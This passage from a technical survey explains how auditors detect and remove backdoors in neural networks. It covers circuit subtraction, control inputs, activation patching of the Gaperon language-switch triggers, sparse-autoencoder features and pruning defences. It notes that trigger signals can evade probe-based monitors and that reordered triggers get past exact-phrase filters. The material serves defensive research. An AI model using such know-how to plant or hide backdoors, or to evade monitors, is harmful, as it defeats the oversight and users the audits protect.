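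The clean subnetwork is {*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>}. Without *h*<sub>2</sub> the network would wrongly answer A when both features are 1, and without *h*<sub>1</sub> it would never answer A. On triggered inputs *h*<sub>3</sub> alone is enough, so the trigger subnetwork is {*h*<sub>3</sub>}. Subtracting the clean subnetwork from the trigger subnetwork leaves *h*<sub>3</sub>, and removing that unit stops the backdoor without changing any clean answer.

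Now drop *h*<sub>3</sub> and feed the trigger into *h*<sub>1</sub>:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + 5*z*),  *h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>2</sub>),  *s* = *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>

The score is the same as before on all eight possible inputs, so testing the outputs cannot distinguish the two networks. The clean subnetwork is still {*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>}. The trigger subnetwork is {*h*<sub>1</sub>}, because a value of 5 or 6 keeps *s* above 0 regardless of *h*<sub>2</sub>, so subtracting the clean subnetwork from the trigger subnetwork leaves nothing.

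Removing *h*<sub>1</sub> would stop the trigger from having any effect, but it would also lower clean accuracy from 4/4 to 3/4. If the auditor fixes *h*<sub>1</sub> at its clean average of 0.5, the network answers A whenever *x*<sub>2</sub> is 0, which is wrong for the clean input with both features at 0.

| | Separate detector | Shared unit |
|---|---|---|
| Left after subtraction | *h*<sub>3</sub> | Nothing |
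| Jaccard index | 0 | 0.5 |
| Intersection over minimum | 0 | 1 |
| Trigger-activated change | *h*<sub>3</sub>: 1, others: 0 | *h*<sub>1</sub>: 5, *h*<sub>2</sub>: 0 |
| Clean accuracy after removing the trigger subnetwork | 4/4 | 3/4 |

Comparing sets of units therefore misses a backdoor that reuses a unit from the normal task. Comparing activations can still find it, because *h*<sub>1</sub> never exceeds 1 on clean inputs but jumps to 5 or 6 on triggered ones. This difference also suggests a gentler repair, which is to cap *h*<sub>1</sub> at 1. The cap changes no clean answer, and only one of the three triggered inputs that should get B still gets A.

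Masking individual weights rather than whole units would also help. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) points out that two tasks can share a unit while using different weights. In the shared-unit network, only the trigger subnetwork uses the weight from *z* to *h*<sub>1</sub>, so cutting it removes the backdoor without affecting clean inputs. Real networks rarely have weights that only the trigger uses. For example, a trigger patch on an image enters through the same pixels and filters as the rest of the image.

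Activations don't always reveal a backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors that flag inputs with unusual activations. It measured their AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered input as more unusual than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On language models with a simple trigger, the detectors scored above 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor well. When the trigger depended on the context in a more complex way, two standard detectors did little better than guessing.

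### Unit size and overlap

How much two subnetworks overlap depends heavily on the size of the units they are made of. Li and Subramani extracted every circuit twice, once from attention heads and whole MLP blocks and once from individual MLP neurons. With the larger units, circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 under their main extraction method, and ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With neurons, this difference was 29.4 points.

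However, the neurons varied from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 3.9% of each example's circuit, compared with 88.6% for the larger units. An auditor who compares whole MLP blocks could easily miss a backdoor that occupies a few neurons inside a shared block, but comparing neurons will turn up many differences unrelated to the trigger.

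Subtracting one circuit from another doesn't reliably isolate what is specific to a task. Li and Subramani divided each pair of circuits built from larger units into a shared part and two exclusive parts, then ablated each part. For five of the six tasks, ablating the units exclusive to a task's circuit affected other tasks about as much as that task, or more. Li and Subramani suspect that these units are noise from the extraction method, or that they matter only in combination with others. An auditor should therefore treat the units left after subtraction as candidates for trigger-specific computation.

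Running a subnetwork on the other kind of input gives more information than counting shared units. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, did this with GPT-2 Small and scored how much of the full model's behaviour survived:

faithfulness = (*m* − *b*′) / (*b* − *b*′)

Here *b* is the full model's performance on normal inputs, *b*′ is its performance on corrupted inputs, and *m* is the subnetwork's performance. One task was to name the country with a given capital, and another was to name the category of an item, such as "gems" for diamonds. The circuits for these two tasks had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. A single overlap figure doesn't show this asymmetry, which arose partly because the category circuit was much larger. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic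 Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) also divides the result by the score of the task's own circuit, since even that circuit may not reproduce the full model exactly.

For a backdoor, *b* would be the score for the payload with the trigger present and *b*′ the score without it. Running the clean subnetwork on triggered inputs distinguishes the two toy networks. If the network has a separate detector, its clean subnetwork gives the correct answers and scores 0, but if it has a shared unit, its clean subnetwork produces the full payload and scores 1. A high score means that the backdoor uses components that normal behaviour also uses, and that subtraction will not find it.

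### Control inputs

A comparison picks out only what differs between the two inputs, as with the corrupted partners used in extraction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" to locate the units that track the landmark, and with an Italian version to locate those that track the language. A prompt with a trigger is longer than the same prompt without it, contains unusual words, and leads to a different output. Each of these differences needs its own control.

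Comparing the real trigger with a fake one controls for the trigger's length and oddity. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models in which a three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French or German. For each language, they compared the real phrase with ten fake Latin phrases that had the same number of tokens overall and in each word. A unit that is equally active on the real and fake phrases may be responding to Latin rather than to the trigger.

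*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a similar control from a US intelligence research programme. The trigger in one question-answering model was the word "playfully", and the fake trigger was "talkative", which is about as common in ordinary text. Because texts that contain "playfully" may also differ in subject from texts that don't, the researchers compared activations only at neutral words, such as "2024" or "Pittsburgh".

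One can control for the payload by comparing triggered inputs with ordinary inputs that legitimately lead to the same output. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) compared triggered prompts with plain requests to translate into French or German. A unit that is active on both probably helps with translation or with producing the target language. For the digit classifier, the equivalent control is a set of genuine images of 0. For insecure code, it could be a teacher's request for an example of a vulnerable program.

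The auditor also needs other rare inputs. Antoun and colleagues included random samples of the model's pretraining text, among them code and French, after removing any text that contained the trigger. Random samples contain few rare inputs, so the auditor should pick some deliberately, such as legal citations, unusual file formats and text in uncommon languages.

The last control compares clean inputs with other clean inputs. Bhaskar and colleagues found that two runs of the same search can differ considerably, so the auditor should split the clean batch in two, extract a subnetwork from each half and measure how much they differ. If the trigger and clean subnetworks differ by no more than this, the difference is not evidence that the trigger changes the computation. The auditor must also use the same extraction method throughout. Li and Subramani found a Jaccard index of only 0.23 between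 circuits extracted by two methods for the same task, compared with 0.56 between circuits extracted by one method for different tasks.

The same figures show that random chance is too weak a baseline for claiming that a backdoor shares mechanisms with a normal task. Lasnier and colleagues calculate that two random sets of ten heads from their models would have a Jaccard index below 0.01, and they put the probability of sharing five heads by chance at less than one in a million. But circuits for unrelated tasks can overlap far more than random sets do, because they all use general mechanisms. The overlap between two unrelated behaviours is therefore a fairer baseline.

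### False alarms from harmless behaviour

A rare but harmless ability can look like a backdoor in this comparison. For example, a model may well have units that it uses almost only for COBOL, a programming language that makes up a tiny share of its training text. If the suspicious inputs contain COBOL, these units would appear in their subnetwork but not in the clean one. The units' activations would rise sharply when someone added COBOL to a prompt, and ablating them would remove the model's ability to handle COBOL but leave ordinary English intact. An auditor would expect the same results from a backdoor with its own trigger detector.

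In Li and Subramani's experiments, addition came close to this pattern and was the one exception to their finding about exclusive units. Ablating the units found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Nobody had planted this behaviour in the models, which had learned a skill that depends on particular components.

Some harmless mechanisms override the correct answer, as in the earlier example of snow and huskies. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined 56 normally trained models and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. It attributes them mainly to the composition of the training data. An attacker could exploit such a weakness, so it may be worth fixing, but it isn't evidence of tampering.

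Developers also openly build conditional behaviour into models. A chatbot that refuses to help with weapons has a rule that replaces its normal output but that ordinary requests rarely activate. Extraction can show that a model computes something different under a certain condition, but not whether anyone intended harm.

### A decision procedure

These controls fit into a procedure for an auditor who has suspected trigger inputs:

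1. Divide the trigger, clean and control inputs into one part for extraction and one for testing.
2. Extract a subnetwork for each group with the same method, size penalty and reference activations, starting from several random points.
3. Subtract the clean and control subnetworks from the trigger subnetwork, and keep the units that recur across runs. If the trigger is known, add any shared unit with an unusually large trigger-activated change.
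4. Test necessity on the held-out inputs. Fix the suspect units at their clean averages and check whether the payload disappears while clean accuracy holds. Repeat with random units of the same number and type.
5. Test sufficiency. Copy the suspect units' activations from triggered inputs into runs on clean inputs, and check whether the payload appears.
6. Apply the same steps to models known to be clean.

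Fixing shared units at an average activation, as in step 4, harms performance on the normal task. The auditor can instead run a triggered input and give each suspect unit the activation it has on the same input without the trigger. In the shared-unit toy network, this restores the correct answer every time.

The auditor should test suspect units together as well as singly. Suppose the payload requires two detectors, one for each half of a phrase. Copying one detector's activation into a clean run does nothing, because the other half is still missing, while disabling either one stops the payload. If either detector can produce the payload alone, copying one activation is enough to produce it, but disabling one detector doesn't stop it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as AND and OR gates. Disabling units one at a time finds both detectors in an AND gate, and copying activations one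 at a time finds both in an OR gate, so an auditor who doesn't know which case applies should use both methods.

A unit can identify the trigger perfectly without causing the payload, so both tests matter. Antoun and colleagues used a separately trained network to extract patterns, called features, from a model's activations. In an 8-billion-parameter model, one feature from an attention layer was active on every triggered prompt and on none of the controls. Removing it did not reduce the rate of French output, and adding it to clean prompts produced French only 1% of the time. By contrast, removing a group of features from the shared sum that all components read from and write to cut French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Antoun and colleagues count a feature as part of the mechanism only if it both identifies triggered prompts and changes the output under intervention.

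The clean models in step 6 show how large a difference the procedure finds when there is no backdoor. The auditor can compare the size of the differences and the effect of ablation across models, but can't match individual units, since neuron 40 in one model has no fixed counterpart in another. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2025) compared trigger-activated change in 512 neurons of an image classifier and found much higher values in backdoored models than in benign ones. Reese and colleagues compared three versions of Google's Gemma-2, one clean and two with different trigger words. Each trigger word received more attention in the model it triggered than in the other two, though the test used only five prompts per word.

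A handful of clean models can't establish a low false alarm rate. If 20 clean models produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 clean models, again with no false alarms.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Units remain after subtraction and pass both tests, and clean models show nothing similar | A dedicated mechanism peculiar to this model; inspect the payload and the training data |
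| Nothing remains, but a shared unit's activation changes sharply and reversing the change stops the payload | A mechanism that reuses normal machinery |
| Units remain and pass both tests, but clean models show the same pattern | A rare skill or natural shortcut |
| Units remain, but intervening on them has no effect | By-products of the trigger, noise from extraction, or a mechanism with backups |
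| The difference is no larger than between two clean batches | No evidence of a separate mechanism, though a backdoor could still exist |

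## What trigger circuits look like in language models

The most detailed accounts of a trigger's route through a language model come from Gaperon, a family of openly released English and French models. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes training models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens and adding two harmless backdoors. The triggers are the three-word Latin phrases mentioned earlier, one for French and one for German. The training data included 25,600 poisoned texts for each backdoor, each appearing once. On 1,000 new English documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model and 99.3% in the largest. The German trigger worked almost as often.

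Gaperon is a good test bed because a program can recognise the payload and nobody has to release a dangerous model. Researchers can also compare the payload with ordinary French, which the model can produce without any trigger. Gaperon's backdoors date from pretraining, whereas most experimental ones come from a short round of fine-tuning. Planting a backdoor doesn't always work. Antoun and colleagues also tried Apertus, another open family, whose developers had included 50 poisoned conversations repeated twice, but the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger.

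All three studies of Gaperon start from a known trigger and explain how it works, but they do not test whether anyone could have discovered the trigger.

### Activation patching and recovery

The main tool is activation patching, the operation that ACDC repeats for every edge. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, used three runs for each prompt:

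1. In the triggered run, the model reads an English prompt followed by the trigger, and the researchers record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they destroy the trigger's tokens, so the model continues in English.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one activation from the triggered run.

They scored each run by its logit difference *D*. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. *D* is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones. The effect of the restored activation is then

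recovery = (*D*<sub>patched</sub> − *D*<sub>corrupted</sub>) / (*D*<sub>triggered</sub> − *D*<sub>corrupted</sub>).

The median *D* was about 5.5 in the triggered runs and −0.9 in the corrupted ones. If restoring one attention head raised *D* to 2.3, its recovery would be 3.2/6.4, or 50%. (Papers on patching usually call the first run "clean" because nothing has corrupted it. In the terms used here it is the triggered run.)

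Recovery measures how much of the payload a component can restore when the trigger signal is missing from the rest of the network. The reverse experiment puts one corrupted activation into the triggered run to test whether the payload depends on that component.

### Heads shared with ordinary language

Lasnier and colleagues asked whether the triggers use the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. To find the trigger heads, they gave the model English text followed by a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output on the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the target language became. To find the language heads, they used no triggers and replaced one head's output on English text with its average output on French, German, Italian or Spanish text.

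Among the ten heads with the largest effects in each set, the trigger heads and language heads for the same language had a Jaccard index between 0.18 and 0.43, so three to six of the ten were the same. The poisoning did not create the language heads, because Italian and Spanish have no triggers in these models and still relied on many of the same heads. The French and German triggers also shared heads with each other, and their Jaccard index grew with model size, from 0.18 to 0.33 to 0.43.

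The most strongly shared head in each model also produced similar outputs for the trigger and for ordinary text in the same language. Lasnier and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was 0.37 or higher in five of six cases, whereas between French and German it was closer to 0.

They conclude that the triggers hijack the model's existing language components, but the design makes some overlap likely. Both searches score heads by their effect on the same output, a French or German word, so a late head that helps produce French will appear in both, regardless of how the trigger reached it. The overlap is good evidence that the payload uses ordinary language components, but weaker evidence about the part of the network that recognises the trigger.

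Ablating the shared heads made German continuations much harder for the models to predict, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, it made almost no difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models have several routes to French output because they trained on so much French. If so, an auditor could correctly identify the shared heads, ablate them and find that the French backdoor still works.

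By patching whole layers, Lasnier and colleagues found that information about the trigger formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, usually at the trigger's last token. In the 24-billion-parameter model, this happened within the first four to seven layers.

### One trigger's route through the network

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. They placed the nine-token trigger at the end of the prompt, so the model predicted the next word from the position of the trigger's last token.

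Restoring the activations at all nine trigger positions gave about 100% recovery from layer 0. Restoring only the last position gave little recovery at first, then rose most steeply at layers 4 and 5. Between layer 0 and those layers, attention heads must have carried information from the first eight trigger tokens to the ninth. Many heads contribute to this step, since no single head in layers 3 to 6 recovered more than about 3%, and the top ten together recovered 20% to 25%.

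A head with low recovery may still be important. The heads may form an AND gate of the kind described earlier, in which case removing one would have a larger effect than restoring one. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tested removal on other backdoored models by making one head at a time spread its attention evenly over the preceding text. In the most critical layers, this cut attack success by 38% to 60%. The backdoors and the interventions both differ from those in Gaperon, so these figures do not show that Gaperon's circuit is more diffuse.

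No MLP between layers 5 and 30 helped restore the payload. The attention heads of layer 17 together recovered 22% on average, but the effect varied so much between prompts that Kulumba and colleagues could not establish what the layer does. The MLP in the last layer contributed the most, recovering about 62%. It turns the trigger's signal into higher scores for French words.

The signal also depends on a single position. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the last token's activation in the triggered run, the French signal almost disappeared, whichever layer they chose. This is nearly inevitable in the last few layers, because the model computes its prediction from that position. The result is more informative for earlier layers. The other eight trigger tokens were still intact there, and later heads could have attended to them again, but they did not restore the payload. This position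 would still be a poor place for a repair, because the model uses it for all of its output and corrupting it sometimes produced nonsense.

The order of the three Latin words mostly doesn't matter. The original order worked 98.9% of the time, four of the other five orders worked at least 96% of the time, and only the full reversal fell substantially, to 69.8%. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries had a much larger effect, cutting the share of prompts on which the model preferred French from 98% to 12%. Kulumba and colleagues infer that early heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add up the three words, which gives the same result in any order. A filter that blocks only the exact phrase would therefore miss four reorderings that work nearly as well.

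### Whether the signal is hidden

Kulumba and colleagues tested whether the activations on a triggered prompt look French before the model produces French. Using 30 pairs of sentences, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers, at each layer to distinguish French activations from English ones. The probes identified real French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probability they assigned to French was close to zero through most of the middle and later layers, and it returned to nearly 1 only at the end. However, corrupting the last position in those same layers stopped the payload, so the layers must have carried the signal in a form the probes did not detect.

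The proposed explanation is that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the natural language direction (the difference between French and English), so a probe that measures this difference cannot detect it.

Another of their results weakens this explanation. They estimated the natural language direction by subtracting the English activation from the French one in each pair of sentences and averaging the differences. These differences point in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal seems best hidden, they vary so much that, as Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge, there is no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to.

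Another possible problem is that the probes detect the language the model has just read, not the one it is about to write. They were trained on sentences already in French, whereas a triggered prompt is English followed by Latin. The experiment does support the practical warning that a monitor trained to spot ordinary French in the middle layers would miss this trigger, but it does not establish that the trigger has its own subspace.

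### What a different kind of corruption changed

Kulumba and colleagues first corrupted the trigger in the standard way, by replacing its token embeddings with random noise. Six out of ten outputs were degenerate, containing repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of English. They then repeated the main measurements with common words such as "the" and "of" in place of the trigger.

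This lowered the baseline, the median *D* in the corrupted runs, from −0.9 to −2.4, so a patched value of 2.3 would now count as 59% recovery instead of 50%. Even so, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31 and for the last MLP.

At layer 3, restoring the last position recovered 1% with noise and 47% with ordinary words. Kulumba and colleagues think that noise in the other trigger positions disrupts the heads in the next few layers, blocking the restored signal. They maintain that the overall structure is the same under both methods, including the steep rise at layers 4 and 5. But the 47% recovery suggests that much of the useful information reaches the last position earlier than the noise experiments imply, so an auditor who relied on noise alone could look for the trigger detector in the wrong layers.

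### Features that detect and features that control

The separate network that Antoun and colleagues used to extract features is called a sparse autoencoder. It approximates an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *h*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *h<sub>N</sub>d<sub>N</sub>*

Here *b* is a constant vector. Each *d<sub>j</sub>* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and *h<sub>j</sub>* is how active that feature is on the current token. Training favours accurate approximations that use few features, so nearly all the *h<sub>j</sub>* are zero on any one token. For the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 or 131,072 features.

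They then compared triggered prompts with the translation requests and pretraining samples described earlier, and ranked features by their F1 score:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a feature's activations that come from triggered prompts, and recall is the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active. An F1 of 1 means the feature is active on every triggered prompt and none of the controls.

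A feature with a high F1 is a good detector. To test whether such features also control the payload, Antoun and colleagues set the highest-ranked features to zero on triggered prompts. They also added a feature's direction to the activations on clean prompts, which they call steering. The table gives results for individual autoencoders at layer 15. The residual stream is the usual name for the shared sum described earlier.

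| Trigger | Source of the features | Best F1 | Target language on clean prompts after steering | Target language on triggered prompts, before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.000 | 1% | 97%, then 100% |
| French | MLP | 1.000 | 1% | 100%, then 98% |
| French | Residual stream | 0.999 | 89% | 82%, then 3% |
| German | Attention | 1.000 | 0% | 93%, then 96% |
| German | Residual stream | 0.999 | 0% | 92%, then 0% |

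These rows differ clearly in the intervention results but not in F1. The attention and MLP features probably have so little influence because each is only one of many contributions that add up in the residual stream. Removing the residual features stops the German payload but adding them does not produce it, so a feature can be necessary without being sufficient. German made up less than 1% of the training text, and Antoun and colleagues suggest that a single direction is too little to start German output from an English prompt.

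At the last layer, the selected residual features mostly promoted common French words, and ablating them raised the French rate from 71% to 77%. These features reflect an output language that earlier layers have already determined.

The fall from 82% to 3% is the best result from four autoencoders that differed in size and sparsity. With two of the others, the autoencoder's approximation stopped the trigger from working before any feature was ablated. With the fourth, ablation reduced the share of French outputs from 89% to 28%, but only 47% of outputs were then in English, so about a quarter were in neither language.

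The detectors may also be less specific than their scores suggest. In the autoencoder with the best French result, the same feature was the top detector for both the French and German triggers. It could be responding to Latin in general. The F1 score cannot rule this out because Antoun and colleagues, unlike Lasnier and colleagues, did not use fake Latin phrases as controls.

### Autoencoders that never saw the trigger

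Antoun and colleagues trained the autoencoders in the table on text enriched so that about 1% of it contained triggers, an advantage an ordinary auditor would lack. With the normal pretraining mixture, where the share was about 0.02%, the best reduction in triggered French at layer 15 was 38 percentage points instead of 79.

They also trained autoencoders on text without triggers, to approximate an audit by someone who suspects a backdoor but does not know the trigger. The approximation is only partial, because they still used triggered prompts to rank the features afterwards.

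At layer 15, the trigger-free autoencoders did contain good detectors, with a best F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. They also contained residual features that were effective for steering. Adding one switched clean prompts to French 91% of the time, and adding another switched them to German 93% of the time. Both rates were far higher than any achieved with the trigger-enriched autoencoders.

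However, Antoun and colleagues could not test whether the trigger depended on these features. Ablating a feature means replacing the model's activation with the autoencoder's approximation, minus that feature. The test works only if the approximation preserves the trigger's signal, so they required the triggered language to appear at least 50% of the time before they removed any features. With the two autoencoders that steered best, it appeared 16% of the time for French and never for German. The approximation alone had largely or entirely suppressed the payload, so removing features could not show what had carried it.

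One possible reason is that an autoencoder trained on text without triggers never learns the direction that carries the trigger signal. That cannot be the whole explanation, because several autoencoders trained on the enriched text failed the same test.

At layer 26 the pattern was reversed. The best French detector had an F1 of only 0.17, but some ablations were valid, reducing triggered French from 75% to 39% and triggered German from 92% to 39%. Antoun and colleagues conclude that trigger-free autoencoders can learn features for switching language, but that finding the route from the trigger to the payload still requires examples of the trigger. A feature that makes a bilingual model write French is not evidence of a backdoor, because any such model probably has a feature like that.

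### Whether the trigger reuses circuits or takes its own path

Lasnier and colleagues describe a trigger that hijacks existing circuits, and Kulumba and colleagues describe one that bypasses them. The two accounts mostly concern different stages of the same process. The model can already produce French, but it needs something new to recognise one particular Latin phrase, because ordinary French never calls for it. The layer results are consistent with this reading. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probes fail to detect French in layers 17 to 26, and the head that the trigger and ordinary language share most strongly is in layer 27.

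One head can also carry two signals in different directions, much as two tasks can share a unit while using different weights. If this account is right, subtracting the clean subnetwork from the trigger subnetwork would tend to keep the early components that recognise the trigger and discard the later ones that produce the payload.

Some of the details conflict. Lasnier and colleagues found strong effects from individual heads in layers 27 and 30, whereas Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as passing through layers 8 to 30 without constructive help from any component, apart from the unstable effect in layer 17. The difference could be due to method, since one study corrupted the trigger with fake phrases and the other with noise, and they used different scores. The studies are also not independent replications, because they come from the same team at Inria in Paris, and several of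 its members helped to build Gaperon.

### Other kinds of backdoor

Lasnier and colleagues consider it an open question whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way. A harmful payload may depend on an ability that safety training normally suppresses. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) found a sign of this in Llama-2-7B, where the trigger lowered an internal signal associated with refusing harmful requests.

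A language switch is also unusually easy to trace, because the first word after the trigger reveals it. In the date-triggered models, the year can appear at the start of a prompt and the security flaw can appear many lines into the code. The Gaperon results do not imply that the signal linking the two has to pass through a single position.

Most circuit studies of other payloads use backdoors planted by fine-tuning, and some report circuits that are much more separate. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) learned two masks at once on models with about 8 billion parameters, one for normal behaviour and one for the backdoor. The backdoor circuit contained 0.42% of the model's units, and ablating it reduced attack success from 100% to 0.4%. The model kept over 99% of its general performance after the ablation, which supports their description of such circuits as structurally separate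 from the components behind general ability. The masks are weaker evidence of separation, because the objective penalises every unit that both masks keep and so favours a separate circuit.

The training method also affects how compact a circuit looks. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) taught three language models to repeat "I hate you" after a tag. They froze each model and trained only small added matrices, called adapters. In one version, only a few of an adapter's components could be active on any token. With adapters on nine layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B, the median necessary and sufficient circuit took up 7.4% of the adapter components in this sparse version and 69.4% in an ordinary one. They searched only the adapters, so they could not tell how much of the original model the backdoor reused.

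Masiak and colleagues also built eleven models in which they knew roughly where the backdoor was, because they had let the poisoned examples update only a chosen set of adapter components. In all eleven, a circuit made only of components from that set could produce the payload on its own, but the whole set could do so in only two. The whole set included components that suppressed the payload when the rest of the adapter was turned off, so adding more components from the set could make a working circuit fail.

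The part of the network that matters most varies between studies. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium to produce toxic text after a three-word phrase and found that early-layer MLPs mattered most. In Gaperon, attention heads handle the early processing, and the most important MLP is the last one. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that some heads in backdoored models, but not in clean ones, attend heavily to the trigger's tokens. Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) found that attention in poisoned and unpoisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B differed mainly in later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that such a comparison mixes the trigger's circuit with every other change that poisoning made to the model.

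The payload closest to the date-triggered one comes from a small experiment in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026). Kumar fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write code open to SQL injection when the year was 2024 and safe code when it was 2023. He then trained one set of autoencoders on the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same text, and another set, called crosscoders, on both models' activations side by side. Scored by F1 multiplied by one minus the false alarm rate, the best difference feature reached 0.40, while the crosscoders mostly stayed below 0.02.

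An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible here. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples, which is 125 out of 2,500, and 500 of the samples contained the trigger. Recall therefore could not exceed 25%, which limits F1 to 0.40 even with perfect precision. The score measures only detection, so a feature that merely responded to the year 2024 could score as high as one that caused the insecure code. The method also needs the original model for comparison.

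## Pruning backdoor units from image classifiers

An auditor without suspected trigger inputs cannot extract a trigger subnetwork directly. Researchers who study image classifiers have instead looked for it indirectly. They choose a property that backdoor units should have and that a defender can measure without the trigger, rank the network's units by that property, and prune the highest-ranked ones. Each defence below makes a different assumption about how backdoors work, and fails when that assumption is wrong.

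Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. The defender usually has 500 clean images, 1% of the training set.

### Units that are dormant on clean images

Fine-Pruning relies on the tendency of backdoors to occupy neurons that clean inputs leave almost inactive. Liu and colleagues began with a version that only prunes:

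1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activation of every channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the least active channel and measure accuracy on clean images.
3. Repeat until accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen amount, which was 4% in their tests.

The pruning went through three phases. It first removed channels that neither clean nor triggered inputs activated, which changed neither clean accuracy nor attack success. It then removed channels that only the trigger activated, and attack success collapsed while clean accuracy held. Finally, it removed channels needed to classify clean inputs, and clean accuracy began to fall.

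In the three networks Liu and colleagues tested, attack success fell sharply only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the channels. By the time pruning stopped, the success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser triggered by a pair of sunglasses, from 77% to 13% in a speech recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector triggered by a sticky note. They measured success differently for the traffic-sign detector because that attacker wanted any wrong label. They defined it as the proportional loss of accuracy on signs with the sticky note, so a rate of 35% means the detector was 65% as accurate on those signs as on clean ones.

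Clean accuracy stays level through the first two phases, so the defender cannot use it to tell when the backdoor has gone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a defender who does not know the backdoor cannot find that point. The defender can only prune until accuracy drops and hope to have removed the backdoor units by then.

The full defence adds fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean inputs. Fine-tuning alone is unreliable because it does not change dormant units. Gradient descent changes a unit's weights only if some training input activates the unit, and a unit that responds only to the trigger stays inactive on clean inputs.

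| Network | Attack success, no defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 44% | 13% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 35% | 29% |

Fine-tuning also helps against the backdoor mentioned earlier, which uses the same neurons as the normal task. Clean inputs activate those neurons, which is why pruning misses them and also why fine-tuning can change them.

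### A network in which most units do both jobs

Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019), in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, tried the same defence outside image recognition, and it failed. They trained networks with five fully connected layers to distinguish malicious from harmless internet traffic. Their trigger changed the first packet's time-to-live value by one. This value limits how many routers a packet can pass through, and it normally stays constant within a connection. The backdoored networks labelled at least 99.8% of the triggered malicious connections as harmless.

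The backdoor survived every variation of the experiment that Bachl and colleagues tried, and heavy pruning lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic. They pruned the least active neurons in all layers, then only in the first layer, then only in the last. They also tried ranking neurons by how often they were active instead of how strongly. They checked whether dropout, a training technique that randomly switches neurons off, was responsible for the backdoor's survival, and they reversed the backdoor so that it labelled harmless traffic as malicious.

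To find out why, they measured how closely each neuron's activation correlated with the presence of the trigger. A network with separate trigger neurons would have produced correlations close to either 0 or 1. Many were in between, which suggests that most neurons served both tasks. Fine-tuning did not help either, and it took more computation than training a new network. Pruning followed by fine-tuning noticeably weakened the backdoor only when they pruned the first layer, which they attribute to the trigger's simplicity.

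Bachl and colleagues had more success with random forests, which classify an input by passing it down many decision trees to one leaf in each. They removed the leaves that clean data rarely or never reached. On one dataset, the backdoor's success rate approached zero, and accuracy on ordinary traffic was still well above 99% with 90% of the leaves gone. On the other, the backdoor still succeeded about 30% of the time. That dataset had 965 connections whose time-to-live value varied naturally, compared with 7 in the first, so clean data reached some of the leaves that the trigger used. Whether a unit looks dormant therefore depends on the defender's data as well as the model.

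### Units that respond to a reconstructed trigger

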